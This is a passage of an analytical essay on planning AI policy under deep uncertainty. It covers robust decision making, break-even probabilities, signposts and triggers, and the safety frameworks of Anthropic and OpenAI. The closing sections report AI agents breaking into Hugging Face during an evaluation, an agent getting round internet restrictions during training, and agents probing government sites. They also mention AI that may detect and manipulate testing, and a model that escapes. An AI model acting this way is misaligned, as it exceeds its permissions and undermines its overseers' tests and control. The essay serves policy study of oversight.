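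Users of the method reply that a model can be useful for comparing strategies even if it's useless for prediction. Their best example is an early study of climate policy, in which RAND analysts examined whether governments should tax carbon, subsidise clean technology, do both or do neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how companies learn about new technology from each other. They kept 1,611 futures that reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. The mid-21st-century emissions in these futures still differed by up to a factor of ten, so the model was nearly worthless as a forecast.

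The comparison was much clearer. A tax, with or without subsidies, consistently beat both doing nothing and subsidies alone. The tax alone was best when new technology spread easily and climate damage was small, and otherwise the combination was best. The analysts had based these findings on only six of the 30 inputs, so they used an algorithm to search the others for a plausible future that would contradict the findings, and it found none.

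This answers part of the objection. The climate analysts could discard any future that failed to reproduce 50 years of data, and they had an established theory of how technology spreads. Frontier AI has a much shorter history and governments have barely begun to regulate it, so there is very little evidence that could rule out a badly wrong model. A large simulation of AI and society would contain many made-up numbers.

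Small models are easier to defend. The weak point of triggered regulation, for instance, is timing, and a simple model of it fits on one line. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every d months, and k doublings separate the threshold from the level at which serious harm becomes possible. Officials take g months to notice that a system has crossed the threshold, and the prepared rules take another a months to come into force. The rules arrive in time if

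k × d ≥ g + a.

If the capability doubles every 7 months and three doublings remain, the government has 21 months. If it needs 3 months to notice and 12 to act, it has 6 months to spare. If the capability doubles every 4 months instead, the government has only 12 months and is 3 months late. It could fix that by bringing the rules into force in 9 months, or by lowering the threshold so that four doublings remain instead of three.

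People who disagree about all of these values can still use the inequality to see which disagreements matter. The inequality does not cover whether the rules work once they are in force, which is much harder to model. An analysis built on it would therefore test only one of the ways triggered regulation can fail, but it would require few invented numbers.

The inequality also shows a limitation of PRIM. Success depends on all four quantities together, so a government that notices a problem quickly can act more slowly and still succeed. The region of failure therefore has slanting or curved edges, but the sides of PRIM's boxes are always parallel to the axes, so any box will include some successes or miss some failures. Analysts can make the boxes fit better by combining related uncertainties into one variable before the search, but this makes the conditions harder to explain to a minister.

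### Who chooses the ranges?

Another objection is that the method still uses probabilities implicitly, as an equal-weight average does, because analysts choose what share of the sampled futures have fast progress. If they added 1,000 slow-progress futures to the earlier example and triggered regulation succeeded in all of them, its failure rate would fall from 20 to 10 per cent.

The box, however, would stay the same. It would still contain 150 of the 200 failures, and its density would still be 83 per cent, because none of the added futures lie inside it. Scenario discovery is less sensitive to this kind of choice than a count of failures, which is a good reason to report the conditions for failure and be wary of the overall failure rate. The density would change, though, if the analysts sampled differently inside the box.

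Some uncertainties have natural limits. Congress could sensibly compensate anywhere from none to all of the uninsured losses, so the terrorism analysts could cover the whole range. The speed of AI progress has no such limits. Analysts can partly deal with this by including futures that match what each party to the decision expects, from AI stalling to AI taking over AI research within a few years.

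Leaving out an uncertainty is more dangerous than choosing a poor range for it. Triggered regulation failed in the UK's Open Frontier scenario because criminals used downloadable models that fell below the thresholds. This written scenario revealed the failure, but a computer model that varied only progress and warning time would miss it, however many futures it ran. This suggests that planners should write and discuss scenarios before they decide what goes into the X row.

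### Errors that everyone shares

If several organisations adopt the same model, they will all share its mistakes. Think tanks that work separately will probably have different blind spots, so when one is wrong another may be prepared. The 2026 proposal for a common open-source model acknowledges that its success could weaken this protection, and suggests that think tanks coordinate explicitly to limit the problem. It also notes that AI companies could use an open model to anticipate what the think tanks will do, but describes this as a minor concern for now.

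The usual remedy is to use more than one model. In *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2023) combined several cost-benefit models with different experts' beliefs about what technologies will cost, and looked for research investments that perform well across them. Lempert also calls for using several models. This only works if the models differ in the respects that matter. Two models of AI progress by researchers who read the same papers and know the same people could easily share an error, such as assuming that dangerous capabilities always show up in tests before anyone can misuse them.

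Building several models also costs more than building one, and many decision makers already cannot afford robust decision making with a single model. Researchers are looking for cheaper versions, in which experts and stakeholders help to build a simple model quickly. This may be the more realistic way for a government to start. The economics ministry and the security ministry could each write down a small model of how triggered regulation would work, using its own assumptions, and the cabinet could prioritize changes that reduce the number of failures in both models.

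## Robustness or expected value: which should decide

A government that knows where each strategy fails still has to choose one. Many users of robust decision making recommend a rule called *robust satisficing*. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) explains it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Ranking strategies by threshold share is a simple version. The alternative is to assign a probability to each future and choose the strategy with the highest expected value.

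The argument for robust satisficing has three premises:

1. The evidence does not justify any single probability distribution over the futures.
2. It is unreasonable to act on an arbitrary distribution.
3. A government should therefore judge strategies without one, by asking in how many futures each strategy is acceptable.

Defenders of expected value reply that every choice made under uncertainty implies some weighting of the possible futures, even if no minister has written the weights down.

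### Does the evidence justify any probabilities?

The first premise has good support. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from a plateau to accelerating progress. The OECD considers current evidence insufficient to rule out any of them. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because AGI has not arrived. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

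But a government that can't rule out a future may still have some idea how likely it is. A cabinet could reasonably put the chance of fast progress without warnings between 10 and 40 per cent, without being more exact. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability and represent it as a set of probability distributions, all compatible with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each assign exact probabilities.

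The range can't run from 0 to 100 per cent, because then no evidence would narrow it. A committee member who starts at 0 or 100 stays there, and the others still fill the gap between. If the range is 10 to 40 per cent, evidence that is three times as likely if that future is coming as if it isn't moves the range to between 25 and 67 per cent. Anyone who recommends monitoring AI and adapting has to accept that some probabilities are more reasonable than others, since otherwise they could learn nothing from the monitoring. The first premise is therefore true of exact probabilities but not of rough ones.

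### Is it unreasonable to act on a best guess?

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not fix every probability, but he still advises policymakers to maximise expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, contrast this advice with the worry behind robust decision making, which is that a policy that is best under one guess at the probabilities may have catastrophic expected results under others that the evidence allows.

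The invented scores for the three example strategies show a mild case of this. These are their expected scores for different chances of fast progress without warnings, if the other three futures share the remaining probability equally:

| Chance of fast progress without warnings | Early licensing | Triggered regulation | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.5 | 68.0 | 47.0 |
| 20% | 58.7 | 62.7 | 42.3 |
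| 40% | 59.0 | 52.0 | 33.0 |

If the cabinet's best guess is 20 per cent, triggered regulation has the highest expected score. But its score falls by more than 10 points if the true figure is 40 per cent, while the score for licensing hardly changes.

Several rules take the whole range into account. The most cautious one compares each strategy's lowest expected score within the range, and it favours licensing by 58.5 to 52. Another uses a weighted average of the best-guess score and the lowest score. The best-guess score has weight c, the decision maker's confidence in the guess, and the lowest score has weight 1 − c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) traces this rule to the 1950s and 1960s. Under it, the cabinet should choose triggered regulation if c is above about 62 per cent. Mogensen and Thorstad object to rules based on the lowest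 score because such rules give the most extreme distribution in the set too much influence.

Many people seem to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite.

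Researchers disagree about whether these choices are rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people treat the bet as if someone might have rigged it. If they are right, we can learn little from the choices about how to plan for the pace of AI progress, which nobody is rigging against the government. The same suspicion might be sensible towards a company's own safety evidence, however. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that theories of ambiguity aversion (a dislike of unknown odds) do not show the choices to be rational. He proposes that people facing unknown odds should aim for robustness instead of trying to avoid such odds.

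Refusing to settle on a probability can also mean missing a guaranteed gain. Suppose one measure gains 15 points if AI progress is slow and loses 10 if it is fast, while another does the reverse. A ministry with no idea of the odds might reject each as too uncertain, even though adopting both guarantees a gain of 5. The philosopher Adam Elga used bets like these in 2010 to argue against imprecise probabilities. Other philosophers have since found decision rules that forbid rejecting both, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that at least one such rule has odd consequences in other cases. Ministries can avoid this mistake by judging measures as a package.

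The second premise is a sound objection to a government that optimises for one guess at the probabilities and ignores the others that the evidence allows. It is much less convincing against a government that starts from a best guess and checks whether its choice would change under those other probabilities.

### Can a government do without weights?

The expected-value reply is strongest against the third premise. Suppose a strategy scores 1 in each future where it is acceptable and 0 in the others. Its threshold share is then its average score, with every future weighted equally. Counting futures is therefore an expected-value calculation with a uniform distribution, which is the kind of arbitrary distribution that the second premise rules out. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this equivalence in 1972 when they proposed an early measure of robustness.

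To avoid this problem, Mogensen and Thorstad consider counting probability distributions instead of futures. The cabinet would ask how much of its range, from 10 to 40 per cent, gives a strategy a good enough expected score. If the minimum acceptable score is 55, licensing meets it across the whole range and triggered regulation across about four-fifths of it. A critic could say that this gives equal weight to every figure in the range, which amounts to a single estimate of 25 per cent.

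The answer to the critic is that exactly one future will come true, whereas no distribution in the range has to be correct, so measuring how much of the range a strategy covers is different from assigning probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. Supporters of robust decision making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists but they don't know it. The answer also doesn't help analysts who count futures rather than distributions, which is the more common practice.

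Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem because they do not count anything. A defender of expected value can still work out which probabilities would justify a choice made under these rules, but a minister can make that choice without believing those probabilities. The choice usually implies only a loose weighting anyway, because a wide range of probabilities would justify it.

### Why "acceptable" and not "best"?

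Someone who accepts counting distributions might still question why we should count those on which a strategy is acceptable rather than those on which it is best. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed choosing the strategy that is best on the largest number of distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two rules to elections in which every distribution has a vote. Starr's rule resembles an ordinary election, where each voter picks one candidate, and robust satisficing resembles approval voting, where voters support every candidate they find acceptable.

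In their example, voters choose between a carbon tax and a combination of tax and subsidy, and the combination wins by 60 per cent to 40. If the ballot lists two versions of the combination and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax wins with 40 per cent against 30 for each version. Approval voting avoids this, because most people who accept one version will accept the other. Officials can divide almost any policy into variants, so under Starr's rule how they list the options could decide the result.

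This protection requires a fixed minimum score, but robust decision making usually defines acceptable performance by regret, which depends on the list of options. Lempert and colleagues defend regret because decision makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give that reason less weight, and they point out that regret is a poor guide to catastrophe because a climate disaster that nobody could have prevented would involve no regret. They concede that some other voting method, with no threshold, may be better than approval voting.

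### Finding the break-even

A break-even calculation, like the one for the economics and security ministries, uses probabilities without requiring anyone to agree on them. Let q be the chance of fast progress without warnings, and let the other three futures share the rest equally. Licensing scores 40 points more than triggered regulation in the future without warnings. In the others it scores 35 less, 15 less and 5 more, an average of 15 less. The two strategies have the same expected score when

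40q = 15(1 − q), so q = 15/55 = 3/11, or about 27 per cent.

Licensing is better above that figure, and triggered regulation is better below it. Voluntary commitments have a lower expected score than licensing at every value of q.

Ministers need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below 27 per cent. Two who put it at 5 and 20 per cent should both favour triggered regulation, and anyone who puts it above 27 per cent should favour licensing. The equal-weight average was so fragile because it put the chance at 25 per cent with four futures, just below the break-even, and splitting the future without warnings into two raised it to 40 per cent.

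In RAND's climate study of taxes and subsidies, analysts similarly mapped which policy was preferable for each combination of two probabilities. One was for severe climate damage, and the other was for new technology spreading through the economy in ways that standard theory does not assume.

Ministers may still disagree about how to divide the remaining probability among the other futures, and the 27 per cent figure depends on that division. If all of it goes to slow progress, the break-even between licensing and triggered regulation rises to 47 per cent, and voluntary commitments are the best of the three whenever q is below 40 per cent. If all of it goes to fast progress with warnings, licensing is ahead whatever q is. Ministers may also dispute the scores, which combine judgements about what each policy would do with judgements about the value of safety and economic benefit. And if their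 estimates of q run from 10 to 40 per cent, the break-even lies inside that range, so they can identify their disagreement but still can't tell which policy to choose.

### Preparing too little or too much

Many people who want early action on AI argue that preparing too little for rapid progress would cost more than preparing too much. The break-even formula shows what this argument needs. If C is the average cost of acting early when it turns out to be unnecessary, and L is the loss that early action prevents when it is necessary, a government should act early if

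q > C / (C + L).

Sarma and colleagues describe the risks of both preparing too late and regulating too early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government is not ready, dangerous systems may be in use without safeguards, and the failure to prepare will be obvious. If it arrives in 2050, the apparent cost of having prepared early is only some spending on experts and evaluation facilities. But early rules could burden start-ups and deter research. They could also concentrate power in a few companies by creating barriers to open-source development, and badly designed rules could hamper defensive uses of AI. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so officials can easily give them too little weight.

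The argument is weaker for a licence than for a team of evaluators, and these invented figures show how much the case for early licensing depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | C | L | Licensing is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example scores are right | 15 | 40 | 27% |
| Early rules cost little and are easy to repeal | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| Early rules entrench large companies and deter research | 40 | 40 | 50% |
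| Licences prevent little of the harm | 15 | 10 | 60% |

An advocate of early licensing has to assume that licences would work, and that an unnecessary licence would do little harm compared with the harm a necessary one would prevent. An opponent who accepts that fast progress is fairly likely has to assume either that licensing would do a lot of hidden harm, perhaps because lost research compounds, or that it would not prevent much harm.

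In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) use cases from American foreign policy to argue for preparation. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's plans. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. But three surprises chosen in hindsight can't show how often planning for the worst wastes money.

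The essay's advice is also milder than its title. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI, and to debate strategies with humility. Preparing for the worst case usually costs much less than adopting the policy that would be best if it happened. A government could draft an emergency licensing law and train staff to administer it without yet requiring anyone to hold a licence. In a 2026 essay that Observatorio Global UDLAP summarises, Sullivan and Feldman instead start from a base case and stress-test policies against more dangerous alternatives.

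### Do extreme futures decide everything?

If a possible catastrophe is bad enough, L is so much larger than C that the break-even falls almost to zero. Suppose triggered regulation scored −10,000 instead of 20 in the future without warnings. Licensing would then be better whenever q exceeded about 0.15 per cent. If the loss were infinite, licensing would be better for any q above zero.

Regulators can't follow that reasoning because they face several extreme risks on one budget. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes this point about the EU's AI Office and national safety institutes. It finds only weak plausibility for scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but accepts that policy has to allow for incomplete information and a lopsided downside. It recommends improving the evidence, which it treats as a safeguard in itself.

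Extreme outcomes can also appear on both sides. If a licensing regime might permanently give one company or government control of AI, C could be enormous too, and the break-even would again depend on the ratio between the two losses. Including only one side's catastrophe in the analysis largely determines its result.

Decision theorists have proposed capping how bad any outcome can be. They have also proposed treating very small probabilities as zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. But someone has to choose the cut-off for those probabilities, and an analyst could push almost any danger below it by dividing the danger into enough separate futures. The cut-off is also irrelevant to a cabinet that puts the probability of the dangerous future at 10 per cent or more.

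Robust satisficing judges a strategy by the share of futures in which it meets a set threshold. This keeps extreme futures from determining the choice, but only because the share doesn't reflect how badly a strategy fails. Leaving that out seems wrong when one failure might be irreversible.

A government can combine the two rules by requiring a minimum score in every future, then choosing the strategy with the highest expected value among those that meet it. Mogensen and Thorstad allow for this when they suggest that robust satisficing could be necessary but not sufficient for a good choice. Suppose the cabinet sets the minimum at 40. Early licensing qualifies, and so does the version of triggered regulation with an emergency power to suspend AI systems. If the other futures again share the remaining probability equally, the second has the higher expected score as long as q is below 40 per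 cent. Ministers whose estimates of q run from 10 to 40 per cent could therefore agree on it, if they believe that a future government would use the power in time.

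## Assumptions, signposts and triggers

A cabinet that relies on an emergency power is assuming that a later government will use it in time. Assumption-based planning is a method for finding such assumptions and deciding in advance what to do if they fail. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe how RAND developed it for the US Army, whose long-range planners had been extending current trends into the future. Like robust decision making, the method starts from an existing plan. It has five steps:

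1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Define signposts that show when one of them is weakening.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which usually aim to keep an assumption true.
5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Identifying assumptions is harder than it looks, because organisations seldom write them down. *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's 2002 book, describes a manufacturer whose plans all assumed that an economic boom would continue. The head of planning seemed surprised when Dewar's team pointed this out in late 2000. The market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn.

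In the second step, planners ask what could happen, not just what will happen. RAND asked 16 analysts and Army officers to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and guessing the Army's role from the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. This kept them from extrapolating from the news. One question was whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman. A "no" would undermine the assumption that the Army would keep its leading role in global stability.

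Signposts must be unambiguous and genuine, and Dewar and colleagues expect ambiguity to be the harder problem. A single United Nations peacekeeping mission, for example, would not show that the UN had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Shell found a clearer signpost in the 1980s, when it was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The platform made sense only if gas prices stayed high, and a thaw between the Soviet Union and the West could flood Europe with cheap Soviet gas. Shell's planners reasoned that a thaw would need a reformer, so they identified likely candidates, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser.

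Dewar explains the last two steps with an unreliable car. Repairing it before an important dinner is a shaping action, and joining a breakdown service is a hedging action. The planner can delay an action until a warning appears if the warning is likely to come early enough for the action to take effect. If no warning is likely, the planner asks whether the action would still help after the assumption had failed. If it would not, the organisation should consider starting it now.

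### The assumptions behind triggered regulation

Triggered regulation already includes signposts for AI capabilities, because its stricter rules depend on them. Assumption-based planning adds a second set of signposts that officials use to monitor the strategy itself. The entries below are illustrative.

| Load-bearing assumption | How it could fail | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
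| Tests can tell when a model crosses a threshold | Models outgrow the tests | Several models score near the maximum | Pay for harder tests | Prepare an emergency power to suspend systems |
| The danger comes from the most capable models | Less capable downloadable models become dangerous | Criminals use downloadable models in serious attacks | Agree release standards with open-weight developers | Strengthen the defences of hospitals and power grids |
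| Companies report fully and on time | Competition makes candour expensive | Outside testers find dangers that company reports left out | Fine late reports and protect whistle-blowers | Train government evaluators |
| Ministers will bring the prepared rules into force | Companies lobby for delay | Ministers cut the regulator's budget or cancel a rehearsal | Have the rules start unless Parliament objects | Agree voluntary release delays with companies |

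The second row covers the weakness that the Open Frontier scenario exposed. Scenario discovery can also suggest signposts, because it identifies the conditions under which a strategy tends to fail, and those conditions are worth watching.

The last row is probably the hardest to monitor. At an Army workshop, Dewar and colleagues found signposts much easier to define for technology than for politics. Rival weapons appear in demonstrations before armies field them, but the participants, despite a concerted effort, found no single event that would clearly signal the Army's withdrawal from its world role. Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to decide who will watch each signpost. An official who reports to the minister should not be the only person checking whether the minister is stalling.

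### Signpost, trigger, tripwire and if-then commitment

People often treat these four terms as synonyms. Suppose evaluators test whether each new AI model can break into ten simulated company networks without human help.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | An observable indicator that a plan's assumption is failing or a certain future is arriving | The number of networks that the best model breaks into |
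| Trigger | The value of the signpost at which a prepared action is to be taken | Six of the ten |
| Tripwire | A trigger whose action follows automatically | At six, the law bars the model's release from that day |
| If-then commitment | An actor's advance promise to take a stated action at a trigger | A company promises to withhold any model that reaches six until outside experts approve its safeguards |

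With an ordinary trigger, somebody still has to act, and may hesitate. A tripwire starts the action automatically, which removes the hesitation but also the chance to notice that the test was faulty. How well an if-then commitment holds depends on what its maker would lose by breaking it. Dewar and colleagues include thresholds in their definition of a signpost, so older planning documents may use "signpost" for what is called a "trigger" here.

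### What a good signpost needs

A signpost should be observable by people outside the organisation that benefits from concealing it. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains in capability. The leading companies are best placed to measure this, but each has commercial and regulatory reasons to withhold the figure. A government that wants to use this signpost will probably need a legal right to the data, or an agreement that binds all the companies at once.

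A signpost also has to give enough warning to complete the prepared action. For security policy, Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring models' capabilities before release, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Policies for workers can respond to observed changes in jobs and wages, but the government has to build the retraining and benefit systems beforehand.

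The signpost should rarely be wrong and should be hard to game. Test questions leak into training data, and companies tune their models to do well on famous tests. On tests of dangerous capabilities, companies can instead have an incentive to score low, because a low score spares them an expensive safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also says that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and it offers no guarantees about the technology. Sarma and colleagues suggest secret test sets, new questions every month and evaluators from outside the AI companies.

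These requirements conflict. Early signs are usually less certain than late ones, and a published test is easy for outsiders to check but also easy for developers to train on. Sarma and colleagues therefore prefer several imperfect indicators to a single decisive one.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose that a danger serious enough to justify the prepared rules is present in 10 per cent of quarters. A test raises the alarm in 90 per cent of the quarters when the danger is present, which is its sensitivity. It stays silent in 90 per cent of the quarters when the danger is absent, which is its specificity. These are the expected results over 100 quarters:

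| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger present | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Danger absent | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Only 9 of the 18 alarms are right. Safe quarters are nine times as common as dangerous ones, so a 10 per cent error rate among them produces as many alarms as the danger does. If p is the share of quarters with the danger, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the chance that an alarm is right is

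s × p / [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)].

With the same test, the chance that an alarm is correct falls as the danger becomes rarer, from about 79 per cent if the danger is present in 30 per cent of quarters to about 16 per cent if it is present in 2 per cent. The absence of an alarm is more reliable here, since the danger is present in only 1 of the 82 quarters without one.

The government could set a stricter trigger. If that lowered the sensitivity to 70 per cent and raised the specificity to 98 per cent, about 80 per cent of alarms would be right, but the test would miss three dangerous quarters in ten instead of one. Or it could run a second, equally accurate test after every alarm and act only if both agree. Then 90 per cent of confirmed alarms would be right, and the pair would miss about two dangerous quarters in ten. This assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently, but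 they might well fail together if their questions had leaked from the same source.

By the break-even rule for acting early, an alarm that is right half the time justifies an action if the loss the action prevents when the danger is real exceeds the loss it causes when the alarm is false. Sending in a team of evaluators easily passes that test, but closing a company's data centres for three months may not. A sensible version of triggered regulation would therefore respond to the first alarm with inexpensive, reversible actions and keep expensive ones for a confirmed alarm.

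False alarms also have political consequences. Isaak Mengesha notes in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* that they damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. In the example, a false alarm occurs about once every three years. A regulator might survive one or two in a decade, but perhaps not a third.

### A signpost that reaches its ceiling

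A signpost can also stop working while officials still rely on it. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking time horizons such as METR's, which measure the length of a task by the hours a skilled person would need. A government that adopted this signpost in 2025 might have set its trigger at 40 hours, a normal working week.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR said measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The government's trigger is therefore useless until METR has longer tasks. Models with horizons of 20 and 100 hours could produce similar readings, and a minister could mistake the lack of an alarm for evidence of safety.

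Sarma and colleagues suggest several-week software projects as a trigger for reassessment, but these also exceed what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, five times the limit. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a law that names a particular test may remain in force after the test has stopped being useful.

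When a model reaches the highest value the test can measure, the law could treat the threshold as crossed until a better test shows otherwise. This would give companies a reason to help pay for better tests, but it would sometimes impose rules on a harmless model because no better test was ready.

### Company safety policies as trigger systems

AI companies have run their own trigger systems since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. In these policies, evaluation results are the signposts, capability thresholds are the triggers and stronger safeguards are the actions. Under Anthropic's original policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could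 not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next threshold.

Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argues that catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer, and that if one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The strongest safeguards in the old policy are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't.

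Two conditions for delay remain, both for "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has a clear lead over all competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither condition covers a close race against careless rivals, which may be when a pause matters most. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

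Anthropic had softened a trigger before. In 2024 it turned a threshold for AI systems that can replicate and adapt on their own into a "checkpoint". Crossing the threshold would have automatically led to stricter safeguards, but it now leads to more evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards. That may well be right, since planners learn more about a danger as it gets closer. The change also shows how hard it is to set a good threshold years ahead.

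The pause pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have brought very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this incentive as one of its justifications for the change. An expensive action can make the signpost that triggers it less reliable. The usual remedy is to separate the people who measure from those who would bear the cost of acting. Anthropic has taken small steps in that direction. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

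Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for the change. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some now consider all such promises worthless. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody would keep. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, partly because the old policy had an escape clause. Once broadened, that clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

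The policy did produce some results. Anthropic built demanding protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it has promised to keep them whatever its competitors do. The triggers therefore seem to have worked where the action was practical for one company, but Anthropic withdrew the more burdensome promises before anyone could see whether it would keep them. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had also reached version 3.4, its fourth revision in just over three months. A regulator that tied its own rules to a company's thresholds would have to keep checking that those thresholds still meant the same thing.

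### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model that meets this threshold can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to cross the threshold.

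The threshold did prompt action. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

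"Critical" therefore triggered safeguards and restricted access, and delayed the release by a few weeks at most. OpenAI followed the same pattern in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company initially released it to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, so restricting access too tightly would also have hurt defenders.

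Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but in software that uses the model directly, the task ends.

A more serious weakness is that OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the tests and can change the consequences. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework in mid-August, when Astra was close to the threshold. The new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs, so the rules may have become stricter, but outsiders could not hold OpenAI to them while it was still changing them.

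### Did thresholds or incidents cause the pauses?

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its work several times between July and September 2026. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical as developments that had shown the growing risks. A preset threshold was therefore part of the background to this pause, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have led to a pause without the incident.

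In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and press accounts differ on why. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India) links the pause to an agent that got round internet restrictions during training on 20 September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press) links it to events over the summer. In both accounts OpenAI was reacting to something its systems had done, and neither mentions a capability score.

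OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains that OpenAI delays a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This is closer to a preset trigger than the September pause was, though a judgement that a model is not ready is much less exact than a published threshold.

On this record, the capability threshold led to safeguards, while the pauses had more to do with incidents. This may be partly because companies' thresholds covered what a model can do, while the incidents concerned what models did without permission. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* had found a similar gap in company policies, which make good use of triggers but keep them internal and sort them by type of hazard. That leaves no planned response for cases such as a model that escapes but does not go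 on to improve itself.

A government could add incident triggers to triggered regulation. For example, if an AI system under test gained unauthorised access to an outside computer, the developer would have to stop that type of test until it found the cause. Such a trigger is easy to define and rarely wrong, as long as someone reports the incident. But it gives no warning of the first incident, so it can supplement capability thresholds but not replace them.

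Based on some of what it learned, OpenAI has since adopted standing rules. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. On 30 November it also called on the leading developers to adopt common thresholds and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first test would be whether people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough, according to the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна (*OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*).

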